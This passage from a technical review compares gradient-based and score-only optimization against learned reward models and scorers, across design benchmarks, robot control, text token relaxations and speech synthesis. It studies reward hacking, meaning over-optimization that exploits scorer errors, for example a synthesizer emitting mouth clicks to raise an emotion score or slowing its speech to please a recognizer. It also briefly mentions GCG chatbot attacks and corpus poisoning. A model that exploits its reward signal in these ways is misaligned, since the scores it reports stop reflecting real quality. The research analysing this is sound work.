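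Trabucco and colleagues proposed to repair the scorer and keep the gradient. Their conservative objective models (COMs) add a term to the scorer's ordinary training loss. While the scorer f is learning, the training program runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on it from real designs, then lowers the score of the designs it reaches and raises the score of the real ones:

loss = ½·E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α·(E_ascent[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

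Here y is the measured value and α sets how conservative the scorer's estimates are. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly in the region where training has corrected the scorer.

Across seven tasks, five of them from the table above, the best COMs designs averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent, 0.674 for CMA-ES and 0.541 for REINFORCE. In the later benchmark, COMs scored 0.944 on Ant Morphology and plain ascent scored 0.293. On Superconductor, the conservative method did worse, scoring 0.439 against 0.518 for plain ascent. The overall gain may come partly from taking fewer steps, but COMs also stayed stable when the search ran longer.

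COMs also use gradient ascent on the scorer, so the Ant result is hard to attribute to gradient access alone. Without corrected scores, gradient ascent ended far below its starting point. The experiment doesn't show whether CMA-ES would improve as much on a conservative scorer, because the training term targets the designs that gradient ascent finds.

### What later studies add

Much of the field has also tried to build scorers that gradient-based search can use reliably. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a 2025 review, describes this as one of the field's two main lines of research. The other is building generative models of good designs.

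*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that a scorer only needs to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes. Accurate values along that path are enough for some searches that compare values, and accurate gradients are enough for gradient descent on convex functions.

Whether gradient access is better or worse than score-only access depends on the scorer's errors, because a scorer can have accurate values and inaccurate gradients, or the reverse. If a scorer is perfect except for an added ripple of 0.01·cos(1000x), its values are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10, so a search that uses only the scores is much safer. If the scorer instead adds 5 to every score, its values are all off by 5, but its gradients are exact.

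Other failures don't depend on gradient access. Qian and colleagues review a proof by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A scorer can learn these functions to high average accuracy from a moderate number of samples. Yet no algorithm can use such samples to guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples contain almost no information about the region that matters for finding it. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tie this limit to the distance between the data and the best designs, and argue that in some cases no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation.

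Two recent papers do less to settle the comparison, because each measures a new method against old ones without isolating the effect of gradient access. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) tested a correction based on the size of the scorer's gradient. It used the two robot-body tasks, the two DNA tasks and 11 optimizers, including CMA-ES and REINFORCE, which never compute that gradient. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still uses gradient ascent and REINFORCE as baselines.

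*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case in which a large error did little harm. Under gradient ascent, the scorer's predictions kept rising, and a gap opened between them and the reference model's predictions. The expected result was adversarial sequences with poor true performance, but even a scorer trained without the best sequences led to decent designs. A widening gap is a warning of over-optimization, but the true value may still be rising, only more slowly than the score.

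### A critic as a scorer

Robot control offers a second measurable objective. A policy is a network that takes a robot's current state, such as its joint angles and speeds, and outputs an action, such as a set of motor torques. The true objective is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. It can be measured by running the policy in a simulator. Actor-critic methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the return from a state s and an action a. This prediction, Q(s, a), is the score. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains the policy by backpropagating through the critic, so it has gradient access to its scorer despite the words "policy gradient" in its name.

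Any optimizer that looks for high predictions tends to select actions the critic overestimates, even if it uses no derivatives. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two predictions averages 10.5.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that following the critic's gradient can have the same effect. They compare two small updates to a policy, one along the critic's gradient and one along the gradient of the true return. The first update gives the higher prediction, since it goes in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The second gives the higher true return for the same reason. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, the inequalities line up:

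prediction for the first ≥ prediction for the second ≥ true return of the second ≥ true return of the first

So the critic overestimates the value of the policy that followed its gradient, or at best predicts it correctly. The argument depends on the direction of the update, not on how the optimizer obtained it, so a score-only method that estimated the same gradient without error would have the same problem.

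Critics have a feedback loop that a frozen image scorer doesn't. The training target for Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. If the critic adds an error of 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the errors accumulate to 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. To measure the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks for a million steps and compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average return over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were clearly too high.

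Their remedy, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in the target. This can make the predictions too low, but the policy avoids actions with low predictions, so the error is less likely to spread. TD3 also updates the policy less often and adds noise to the actions in the target. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the noise gives nearby actions similar values, which keeps the policy from overfitting to narrow peaks. The theory section's argument that noise filters out fine ripples applies here too.

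TD3 still trains its policy by backpropagating through one of its critics, and it outperformed earlier methods on all seven control tasks Fujimoto and colleagues tried. As with COMs, improving the learned scorer made its gradient more useful.

### One critic, with and without its gradient

*Design-Bench* couldn't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the scorer, because each method had its own scorer. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) came much closer in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained critics on fixed datasets, without any policy influencing the critics, then used each critic to train policies in three ways.

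Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the actions in the dataset, weighting each one by exp(α(Q − V)), where V is the typical value of that state. It uses the critic's values but never its gradient. SfBC draws several actions from an imitation policy and picks the one with the highest Q. DDPG+BC backpropagates through the critic and adds a term that rewards the policy for staying close to the dataset's actions.

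Park and colleagues ran 15,488 training runs over eight environments with two kinds of critic in each, varying the amount of data. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. These are some of the average scores in the simulator, where higher is better:

| Task | AWR | SfBC | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 78 | 89 | 131 |
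| Four-legged robot, chosen goals in a maze | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot, one task in a maze | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Robot arm working from camera images | 23 | 14 | 20 |

SfBC beat DDPG+BC on one of the maze tasks, so the gradient didn't always win.

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, its actions stay within the range of actions in the data, while a policy trained with the gradient can go a little beyond it. Second, its exponential weights let a few examples dominate. An example with weight e¹⁰ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Third, because every weight is positive, AWR makes even the bad actions in the dataset more likely, and with limited data it can end up imitating all the actions there.

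The last two reasons apply to AWR, not to score-only access in general. A policy gradient with a baseline makes below-average samples less likely and can draw new ones. SfBC's selection step doesn't have these two flaws, but SfBC also trailed DDPG+BC on most of the tasks above, probably because it can only pick from actions that the imitation policy produces. The results are good evidence that using an imperfect critic's gradient can yield more true value than using only its scores, but they don't show that this beats a well-tuned policy gradient.

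### What the penalty changes

All three methods restrain the policy, and Park and colleagues say this is to avoid exploiting the critic's errors. The study therefore does not test unrestrained gradient ascent.

The experiments varied the strength of the restraint. On the large maze task, DDPG+BC with a strong imitation term improved mainly when it had more data for training the policy. With a weak term, it improved mainly when the critic had more data, which suggests that the critic's errors had become the limiting factor. An intermediate strength did best across the whole range. AWR depended on policy data at every strength tested, so it was less exposed to the critic's errors but also gained less from a better critic.

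The earlier one-variable example has the same three regimes. Subtracting a penalty of (c/2)·x² from the learned score x moves the optimum to x = 1/c. With c = 4, the search stops at x = 0.25, where the true value is only 0.22. With c = 1, it reaches the best design. With c = 0.25, it goes to x = 4, where the true value is −4. Adding a penalty can therefore turn a gradient method's terrible result into an excellent one, even with the same critic.

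Taking only a few gradient steps can also act as a restraint. Park and colleagues tried adding a small multiple of the critic's gradient to each action at test time. The method has no explicit penalty, but it takes a single step from an action chosen by a restrained policy. It improved on the original policy and on SfBC in many tasks, often by a wide margin.

### From robots to pictures and text

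These tasks are poor tests of the type claim because most of them have few variables. An action has three components in Hopper and six in Walker, two standard walking tasks, while Stable Diffusion's compressed image has 16,384. Random sampling can explore nearly every direction when there are only six components, so there are unlikely to be many fragile patterns that only a gradient could find. Hopper Controller is the main exception, with 5,126 variables. Gradient ascent beat both score-only methods there, but its median design still scored poorly, at 0.092.

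In another respect, the design tasks may exaggerate the danger for images. Gradient ascent changes each design variable directly, without the partial protection of a pretrained image generator. The COMs scorer is also a network with two hidden layers, trained from scratch on thousands of examples, while image scorers usually build on CLIP, which learned from a much larger collection of pictures. It's hard to say whether building on CLIP makes a scorer's errors rarer or just harder to recognize.

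The near-tie between gradient and score-only methods on TF Bind 10 is little guide to what would happen with a chatbot's reward model. The TF Bind 8 training set contains half of all possible sequences, and the TF Bind 10 set contains about 5%. By contrast, a preference dataset covers a negligible share of possible replies, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies of 100 tokens. Gradient ascent is also easier on DNA, because it adjusts the probabilities of just four letters at each position and doesn't have to keep the result grammatical.

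## Why discrete tokens block the gradient and how relaxations restore it

A language reward model is as easy to differentiate as an image scorer, but the gradient can't pass through the random sampling of each token to reach the language model. Relaxations restore a gradient by replacing each token with something continuous, at least for the backward pass. This gradient differs from the true one, and following it can push the optimizer toward scores that no real text would get.

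### Where the derivative stops

To pick a token, a language model first computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ into probabilities π:

πₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The program draws a token k from these probabilities. The reward model then looks up row k of its embedding matrix E, which gives a vector e of perhaps 2,000 numbers. Its remaining layers compute the score from the vectors of all the tokens in the reply.

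Multiplying a one-hot vector z, with a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else, by E gives the same row as looking up token k. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins point out in *ADAPT* (2026), the multiplication is differentiable even though the lookup isn't, since a row number has no derivative. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to e, the derivative with respect to entry k of z is Eₖ·g. The gradient therefore runs from the score back to z, and π varies smoothly with the language model's weights, so the only gap is the random draw between π and z. Each drawn token also becomes part of the language model's input, so a reply of 100 tokens has 100 of these gaps.

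The average score has no such gap. For a single token, it is the sum of πₖ times the score of token k, which is a smooth function of the weights. Computing its exact gradient would require scoring every token in the vocabulary, or every possible reply for a longer text. A policy gradient gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient from samples. Relaxations use g instead, and their estimates are generally biased, so the two methods no longer have the same mean estimate that they had for images.

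A derivative can run through the reward without giving gradient access in this sense. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to write out its reasoning and then predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward rose with the probability the model gave the right answer, so it depended on the weights through both the reasoning text and the prediction. They used a policy gradient for the text, because sampling discrete tokens blocks backpropagation, and backpropagated through the prediction with the text held fixed. The backpropagated part changes how the model rates a given text but contains no information about how to change the text.

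### Soft tokens

A soft token replaces the drawn token's embedding with the average embedding under the model's probabilities:

e_soft = Σₖ πₖEₖ

Every step is now differentiable, but things can still go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the scorer is r(e) = 4e(1 − e) + e. The real tokens score 0 and 1. If the language model picks token 1 with probability p, its true average score is p, which is highest at p = 1.

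The soft token in this example is e = p, and its score is 4p(1 − p) + p. The slope is 5 − 8p, which reaches zero at p = 0.625, where the score is 1.5625, higher than any real token's. Rounding to the more probable token gives a score of 1, and drawing a token at random gives 0.625 on average. Training stops at p = 0.625 because the gradient pushes p back down beyond that point, whereas a policy gradient would keep raising p towards 1.

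The bias arises because neural reward models are nonlinear. If the scorer r were linear, the score of the average embedding would equal the average score, and the soft token would give the exact gradient. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) argues that because reward models learn only from real token embeddings, their feedback on a mixture is reliable only when the mixture lies close to a real token.

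### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator

An ordinary soft token blends all the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, whereas a real draw picks one. Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, is closer to a real draw. It builds on an exact method of sampling. For each token, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the noise Gₖ = −ln(−ln u), adds it to ln πₖ and picks the token with the largest total. This picks token k with probability exactly πₖ. Picking the largest has no useful derivative, so Gumbel-softmax uses a softmax with a temperature τ instead:

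yₖ = exp((ln πₖ + Gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The reward model then receives the mixture Σₖ yₖEₖ. The mixture is nearly a single token at low temperature and nearly an even blend of the whole vocabulary at high temperature. With the noise held fixed, it varies smoothly with the weights.

In the two-token example with p = 0.5 and τ = 1, the mixture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average score is 1.17, while the true average is 0.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 removes most of this bias, bringing the average down to about 0.60. But only about 15% of draws now fall between 0.05 and 0.95. The derivative is small for the rest and up to ten times its former maximum near a tie, so the gradient varies a lot from sample to sample. To deal with this, Jang and colleagues started at a high temperature and gradually lowered it.

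The straight-through version gives the reward model the real token z with the largest total, so every score belongs to real text. It uses the derivative of the mixture y only in the backward pass. In code, the input is z + y − stop(y), where stop() treats y as a constant. The slope is still a problem because the program measures it at a real token but applies it to a change in a mixture. In the example, the slope is 5 when the draw gives token 0 and −3 when it gives token 1, so both point towards the middle.

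How much this matters depends on the temperature. At a very low temperature, the derivative of y is large only near a tie, where either token is equally likely to win, so the slopes average to (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is correct. At a very high temperature, each slope counts as often as its token appears, so the average is proportional to 5 − 8p and is again zero at p = 0.625. Training would then settle on a probability that suits a mixture, even though the scorer never evaluated a mixture. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the straight-through version in general: lower temperatures reduce bias but increase variance.

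A biased gradient can still work better than a noisy unbiased one. Jang and colleagues trained small networks to complete handwritten digits, using internal variables that each took one of ten values. They tuned the learning rate for every method and rounded the variables when testing. The error was 73.1 with the score-function estimator, 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, and 59.7 with its straight-through version. The networks had at most a few dozen discrete variables, and the experiment did not include a learned scorer.

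### Predicting the effect of a swap

Another approach keeps the text real and uses the gradient to predict which edits would raise the score. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed it to make text classifiers fail by changing a few characters. Swapping one token for another changes the score by approximately

(E_new − E_old)·g

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. Checking every swap directly would take about 5 million forward passes for a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

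The estimate assumes that the scorer is linear between the two embeddings. In the two-token example, the slope at token 0 is 5, so the estimated change for swapping 0 to 1 is +5, but the true change is +1. The slope at token 1 is −3 and swapping back is a move of −1, so the estimated change is +3, but the true change is −1. An optimizer that chose swaps by these estimates would alternate between the two tokens forever.

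Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacking chatbots, uses the estimates only to choose candidates. It then scores each candidate as real text and keeps the best. In the example, this check would show that swapping back to token 0 makes the score worse.

According to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the gradient identifies the best token swap 9% of the time and comes within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of thousands.

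Cardoso and colleagues got less encouraging results when they searched for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although the biggest improvements clustered near the top. GCG beat BEAST, a gradient-free search, on only 56% of 486 features. GCG did better on features in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. A reward model computes its score after its last layer, so the gradient's advantage might be small there as well, though a feature and a reward score are different targets.

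Swap estimates and straight-through training err for the same reason. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the plain straight-through estimator, which has no Gumbel noise, averages to the exact gradient formula with swap estimates in place of the true score differences. In the example this gives 5(1 − p) − 3p, or 5 − 8p. The paper's alternative, ReinMax, averages the slopes at the two tokens. For the swap from 0 to 1 this gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is exactly the true change because the example's scorer is quadratic. For other scorers the average is only a better approximation. ReinMax needs no extra derivatives, because its estimates produce this average over many samples. Liu and colleagues tested it on small generative models and similar problems, not on reward models for text.

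### Different vocabularies and long replies

A soft token works only if entry k stands for the same token in the language model and the reward model. Many pairs of models have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) avoided this problem by building both models from the same base model, but that approach rules out many existing reward models. Policy-gradient methods don't have this limit because they pass finished text to the reward model, which can split it with its own tokenizer.

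Tejaswi and colleagues tried a simple fix for LLaDA, a language model whose vocabulary overlaps with those of their reward models by only 45% to 55%. They gave every token that the reward model lacks an embedding of zero. These tokens get no gradient, and they shrink the soft token towards zero. If 40% of the probability is on missing tokens, the remaining embeddings in the mixture have a total weight of only 60%. The straight-through trick also loses its main advantage, because sampling a missing token gives the reward model a zero vector instead of a real embedding.

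Memory is the other practical limit. Policy-gradient training can generate a reply without recording derivatives, then compute the probabilities of all its tokens in a single pass. To backpropagate through generation, a program must store or recompute the intermediate values of every step, because each soft token is an input to the next step. It must also keep a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Nel gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 64-token reply needs about 2 million probabilities. Nel kept only the 256 most probable tokens at each position, which cut this to 16,384, and recomputed intermediate values during the backward pass. Nel still limited replies to 64 tokens on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

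Keeping only the top 256 tokens also limits which exploits gradient-based optimization can find. A rare token outside that group gets no direct gradient from the reward model, even if it would score highly.

### Mixing real and soft tokens by entropy

Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, tries to use soft tokens only where they are safe. It works on diffusion language models, which start with a reply that is all blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the model predicts token probabilities for every blank. EntRGi uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the logits behind these probabilities, usually three times, before the program fills in the next token. The gradient doesn't pass through the language model or change its weights, which avoids most of the memory problem.

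They identify two errors. A soft token may lie far from every real embedding, where the reward model is unreliable. A straight-through token is always real, but it may lie far from the soft token that the gradient is supposed to adjust. EntRGi gives the reward model a compromise between the soft token and a randomly drawn real one:

e = (1 − w)·e_soft + w·e_real, with w = H/ln K

Here K is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ πₖ ln πₖ. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and ln K when all tokens are equally likely. When the entropy is near zero, the soft token is already close to a real one, so EntRGi uses it almost unchanged, but when the entropy is high, it relies mostly on the drawn token. The backward pass treats the correction as a constant.

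The formula gives little protection against an even split between two tokens in a real vocabulary, because the split's entropy is only 0.69 while ln K is about 11, so w is 0.06. If the example's two tokens belonged to a vocabulary of that size, the reward model would still return about 1.56 at p = 0.625. In a two-token vocabulary, w would be 0.95 at the same p, and most of the false gain would disappear. But the average gradient would still be 5 − 8p, because the average input would still be p and this scorer's slope is linear in its input.

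Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi on Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, against a reward model with 1.7 billion. The other methods were ordinary soft tokens, a straight-through method called APS, and drawing four replies without any gradient. They scored the finished text, so no result includes a mixture. LMUnit, a separate and much larger model, also graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity. Each cell gives the reward model's score for the best of four replies, followed by LMUnit's grade:

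| Method | RewardBench 2 prompts | JudgeBench prompts | RM-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no gradient | 2.99 / 4.15 | 1.65 / 3.91 | 5.11 / 4.02 |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 / 4.22 | 2.30 / 3.97 | 5.45 / 4.02 |
| Straight-through (APS) | 3.62 / 4.22 | 1.87 / 3.93 | 5.11 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 / 4.25 | 2.44 / 3.98 | 5.70 / 4.04 |

EntRGi did best overall, but its lead over ordinary soft tokens is small, and on RewardBench 2 the soft tokens scored slightly higher. The paper assumes, but does not measure, that reward models become less reliable away from real tokens. If this effect were large here, soft tokens should have come last among the gradient methods, but they beat APS on all three sets of prompts. With much less random sampling, however, soft tokens fell behind. On RewardBench 2 they scored 2.19, against 2.95 for APS and 3.07 for EntRGi.

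The comparison with best of four favours the gradient methods, because three gradient steps roughly halve the speed of generation. With one gradient step, the speeds were about equal. In a test of that setting on 32 prompts, EntRGi's best reply scored 2.64 against 2.49 for best of four, but 1.77 against 1.89 with a smaller reward model. Its average reply scored higher with both reward models.

LMUnit's grades rose along with the reward or stayed nearly level, so three gradient steps caused no obvious over-optimization. Tejaswi and colleagues report that the grade collapses beyond four steps, but that seems too strong for their numbers. Between four steps and five, the grade fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on RM-Bench for three sizes of reward model, and it hardly changed on RewardBench 2. For two of the three reward models, the RM-Bench reward fell too, so the optimizer was probably just doing a worse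 job.

Even with LLaDA's mismatched vocabulary, EntRGi beat best-of-four sampling on every set of prompts under both reward models. Tejaswi and colleagues also trained language models to imitate their own guided replies. After equal numbers of training steps, these models reached rewards up to 0.90 higher than models trained with a policy gradient, but they were faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. For these runs, they report only the reward model's score, so we can't tell whether the replies improved.

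### What survives rounding

Relaxation gives an optimizer many more inputs on which the scorer can be wrong. The example has only two real inputs, but a whole line of mixtures between them. With a full-sized vocabulary, the mixtures at each position fill a region with as many dimensions as the embedding, and a reward model is trained only on isolated points in that region.

Rounding discards many of these errors. The mixture that scored 1.5625 becomes a token that scores 1 or 0. Any exploit that remains must be real text, which a policy gradient could also sample in principle. Image generators have no comparable step, so a texture made of tiny pixel changes reaches the user almost intact. A developer can measure the errors due to relaxation without human raters by rounding the text and scoring it again with the same reward model. This check can't detect overrated real text, because rounding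 doesn't change its score.

The discarded errors still affect training, because the gradients from mixtures have already changed the weights. In the example, these gradients hold p at 0.625, while a policy gradient would raise it to 1. The errors therefore make the language model worse if token 1 is the better answer, but they keep it from always producing token 1 if that token is an exploit.

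## Experiments that train token generators by backpropagation and by reinforcement learning

Several recent speech synthesizers are language models that emit audio tokens instead of words. A speech team at Alibaba has trained one such model both by backpropagating through its tokens and by policy gradient, which is probably the most direct comparison of the two methods for token generators. The evidence from experiments on text and DNA is less direct, though the DNA experiments have better checks on quality.

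### A scorer that reads speech tokens

*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced DiffRO, the team's backpropagation method. In the synthesizer, a language model converts text into tokens that each stand for a fraction of a second of speech, and two further networks turn the tokens into sound. DiffRO's scorer predicts the original text from the tokens before they become sound, and the score is the log-probability it assigns to the correct text. The researchers built the scorer by replacing the audio input of an existing speech recognizer with an embedding table for speech tokens, so the scorer's vocabulary matches the language model's. During training the tokens pass through Gumbel-softmax, so the gradient can run from the score into the language model's weights.

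Scoring tokens avoids having to synthesize audio, but the score may not reflect the quality of the audio that people hear. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers added a second score, a prediction of audio quality from 1 to 5, and trained the language model towards chosen values of it. With a target of 2, the predicted quality of the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20. But DNSMOS, a separate network that rates finished audio, gave 3.77, close to the 3.84 it gave the original model. When the researchers converted the finished audio back into tokens, even the training scorer rated them at 3.47. The researchers think the language model learned to emit noisy tokens, and that the later networks, which had learned from clean speech, removed most of the noise.

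The same gap appears when the aim is better audio instead of worse. A target of 4 raised the token rating by 0.14 but the DNSMOS rating by only 0.02. The later networks therefore discard part of any change that affects only the scorer, somewhat as rounding does for soft tokens.

Policy-gradient training on the same token ratings would also reward noisy tokens, but the paper doesn't test it. It compares DiffRO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse recordings. DiffRO had the lower word error, but the researchers chose DPO's pairs by both word error and speaker similarity, so the two methods optimized different scores.

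### DiffRO against GRPO

In a second paper, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the synthesizer CosyVoice2-0.5B with DiffRO and with GRPO. Both methods had a KL penalty of strength 0.1, and GRPO drew eight token sequences for each text. They measured word error, the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong when it transcribes the synthesized speech. They also measured how closely the voice resembles the speaker it is supposed to copy, which is not part of the reward.

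| Training | Word error, Chinese | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Word error, English | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.280 | 77.64 | 6.074 | 70.87 |
| DiffRO | 3.418 | 77.00 | 5.690 | 70.01 |
| GRPO | 3.710 | 77.26 | 5.974 | 70.26 |
| Both combined | 3.782 | 77.04 | 6.239 | 70.13 |
| Both, with sample filter | 3.381 | 76.73 | 5.401 | 69.97 |
| Both, with filter and duration reward | 3.330 | 77.37 | 5.279 | 70.41 |

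DiffRO reduced word error more than GRPO did, but it also lost slightly more speaker similarity. Relative to the improvement, its loss was not clearly larger. For each point of Chinese word error removed, DiffRO lost 0.74 points of similarity and GRPO lost 0.67. The corresponding losses in English were 2.2 points for DiffRO and 6.1 for GRPO, but GRPO reduced English word error so little that its ratio could easily be due to chance.

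It's also debatable whether this loss of speaker similarity is an exploit. The scorer doesn't measure voice, so the voice can drift without any error in the scorer. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with DiffRO and interprets it as a sign that a "hacking" problem persists. The largest reported drop in speaker similarity is on difficult English sentences, where DiffRO lowered CosyVoice 2's similarity from 66.7 to 62.4 while cutting its word error from 11.96 to 10.25. The paper suggests adding speaker similarity to the reward, though this could increase word error.

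The methods differed more clearly in how long they could train stably. Every run beat the original model during the first 1,000 steps, but after about 1,500 steps GRPO deteriorated rapidly while DiffRO stayed stable. This counts against the simple thesis that gradient access reliably makes exploitation faster or more severe, because if that were true, DiffRO should have failed first.

Gao and colleagues' GRPO result is weaker evidence about over-optimization in particular. A run can get worse because the generator exploits the scorer, and then the score keeps rising. It can also get worse because training has become unstable, and then the score falls too. Gao and colleagues don't establish which happened in the GRPO run. Instability seems quite possible, since GRPO magnifies trivial differences between the eight readings of a sentence once all of them are almost equally accurate.

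The two methods may also have used different scorers. The paper labels both rewards as recognition accuracy, but it says GRPO's could come from either an ordinary recognizer that takes the finished audio as input or a token-based recognizer like DiffRO's, and it doesn't specify which one the experiment used. In the first case, GRPO's scorer would have evaluated the audio itself and could not have rewarded token patterns that disappear before the audio stage. Even with the same network, the rewards would differ, because DiffRO maximizes the log-probability of the correct text, while recognition accuracy counts correct words and changes only in jumps. The experiment therefore compares two training recipes that differ in more than gradient access.

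Combining DiffRO with GRPO gave worse results than DiffRO alone, and in English worse results than no training. The researchers traced this to the varied sequences drawn for GRPO, some of which repeat tokens many times and never stop. Applying the DiffRO gradient to those sequences did harm. When the researchers applied the gradient only to samples with above-average GRPO rewards, word error was lower than with either method alone.

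Synthesizers can exploit recognition rewards by speaking slowly. Gao and colleagues mention earlier findings that synthesizers slow down during reinforcement learning because slow speech is easier for recognizers to transcribe. They added a reward for keeping to the group's median length, and both word error and speaker similarity improved. Slowing down changes the whole recording, and training can find this exploit by sampling because some readings of a sentence are always a little slower than others.

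Word error is an imperfect measure of good speech. On a Chinese test set that Du and colleagues used, a recognizer made errors on 1.26% of characters in recordings of real people. After DiffRO, the error rates for speech from the two sizes of CosyVoice 3 were 0.71% and 0.75%. The test recognizer is separate from the training scorer, so the gain isn't specific to the network used in training. But the synthetic speech was already slightly easier to transcribe than human speech before DiffRO, so reducing errors further may not make it sound better. Gao and colleagues found a hint of this when they added a reward for varied tokens and pitch. Word error rose slightly, but they report that this version did best with listeners.

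### Clicks that raise an emotion score

*RRPO*, the source of the claim that the analytical gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model, gives a clearer example of an exploit. The paper used DiffRO to train CosyVoice2 to speak with a chosen emotion, with an emotion classifier as the scorer. It reports that the model learned to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which raised the emotion score but made the speech sound worse.

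To measure the damage, 20 native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances, ten for each of five emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison included supervised fine-tuning, which trains on emotional recordings without a scorer. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
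| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| DiffRO with a hardened scorer (RRPO) | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

*RRPO* calls DiffRO's naturalness substantially lower than that of supervised fine-tuning, but the intervals overlap. The difference is 0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.15 if the ratings are independent, so it could be zero. A paired analysis might give a firmer answer, because the same people presumably rated all the models. DiffRO's naturalness is also only 0.04 below that of the original CosyVoice2.

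Listeners rated emotion higher for DiffRO than for supervised fine-tuning, so DiffRO's score probably didn't come from artifacts alone. DiffRO also has the widest interval on both measures, possibly because clicks spoiled only some recordings. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

The experiment has no policy-gradient arm, so it can't show that backpropagation amplified the exploitation of the classifier's errors. A GRPO run against the same emotion classifier might have produced the same clicks. CosyVoice 3's tokens each cover 40 milliseconds, and if CosyVoice2's are similar, one or two tokens could be enough for a click, whereas an image texture is made of thousands of coordinated pixel changes. Sampling would occasionally produce those tokens, and a policy gradient would reinforce them. Clicks also survive the conversion from tokens to sound, although that conversion removes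 much of the noise in the quality experiment.

*RRPO* argues that backpropagation amplifies exploitation because it supplies the precise direction and size of each update, while methods like GRPO only estimate the direction. But the Gumbel-softmax gradient is biased, so it is precise for a slightly different objective. Its low noise may well help training find clicks sooner, but that would support the claim about speed rather than the one about amplification, and *RRPO* doesn't report how quickly the clicks appeared.

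### Hardening the emotion scorer

The RRPO method still uses backpropagation but modifies the scorer, an emotion classifier. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 labelled Mandarin recordings by one male speaker, using three techniques to make its errors harder to exploit.

Label smoothing makes the training labels slightly uncertain. With five emotions and the smoothing value used in the paper, the correct emotion gets a target probability of 92% and each of the others gets 2%. The paper defines the reward as the negative of the classifier's training loss, so smoothing should also affect the generator. The reward is highest when the classifier is 92% sure of the emotion and falls if its confidence rises further.

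The classifier also trains on mixed recordings. The training program overlays a stretch of one recording on another at a random relative loudness, then weights the two emotion labels by the length and energy of the added part. This is meant to make predictions change gradually between examples. It seems well suited to limiting the effect of clicks, since a short burst of sound should then change the prediction only a little.

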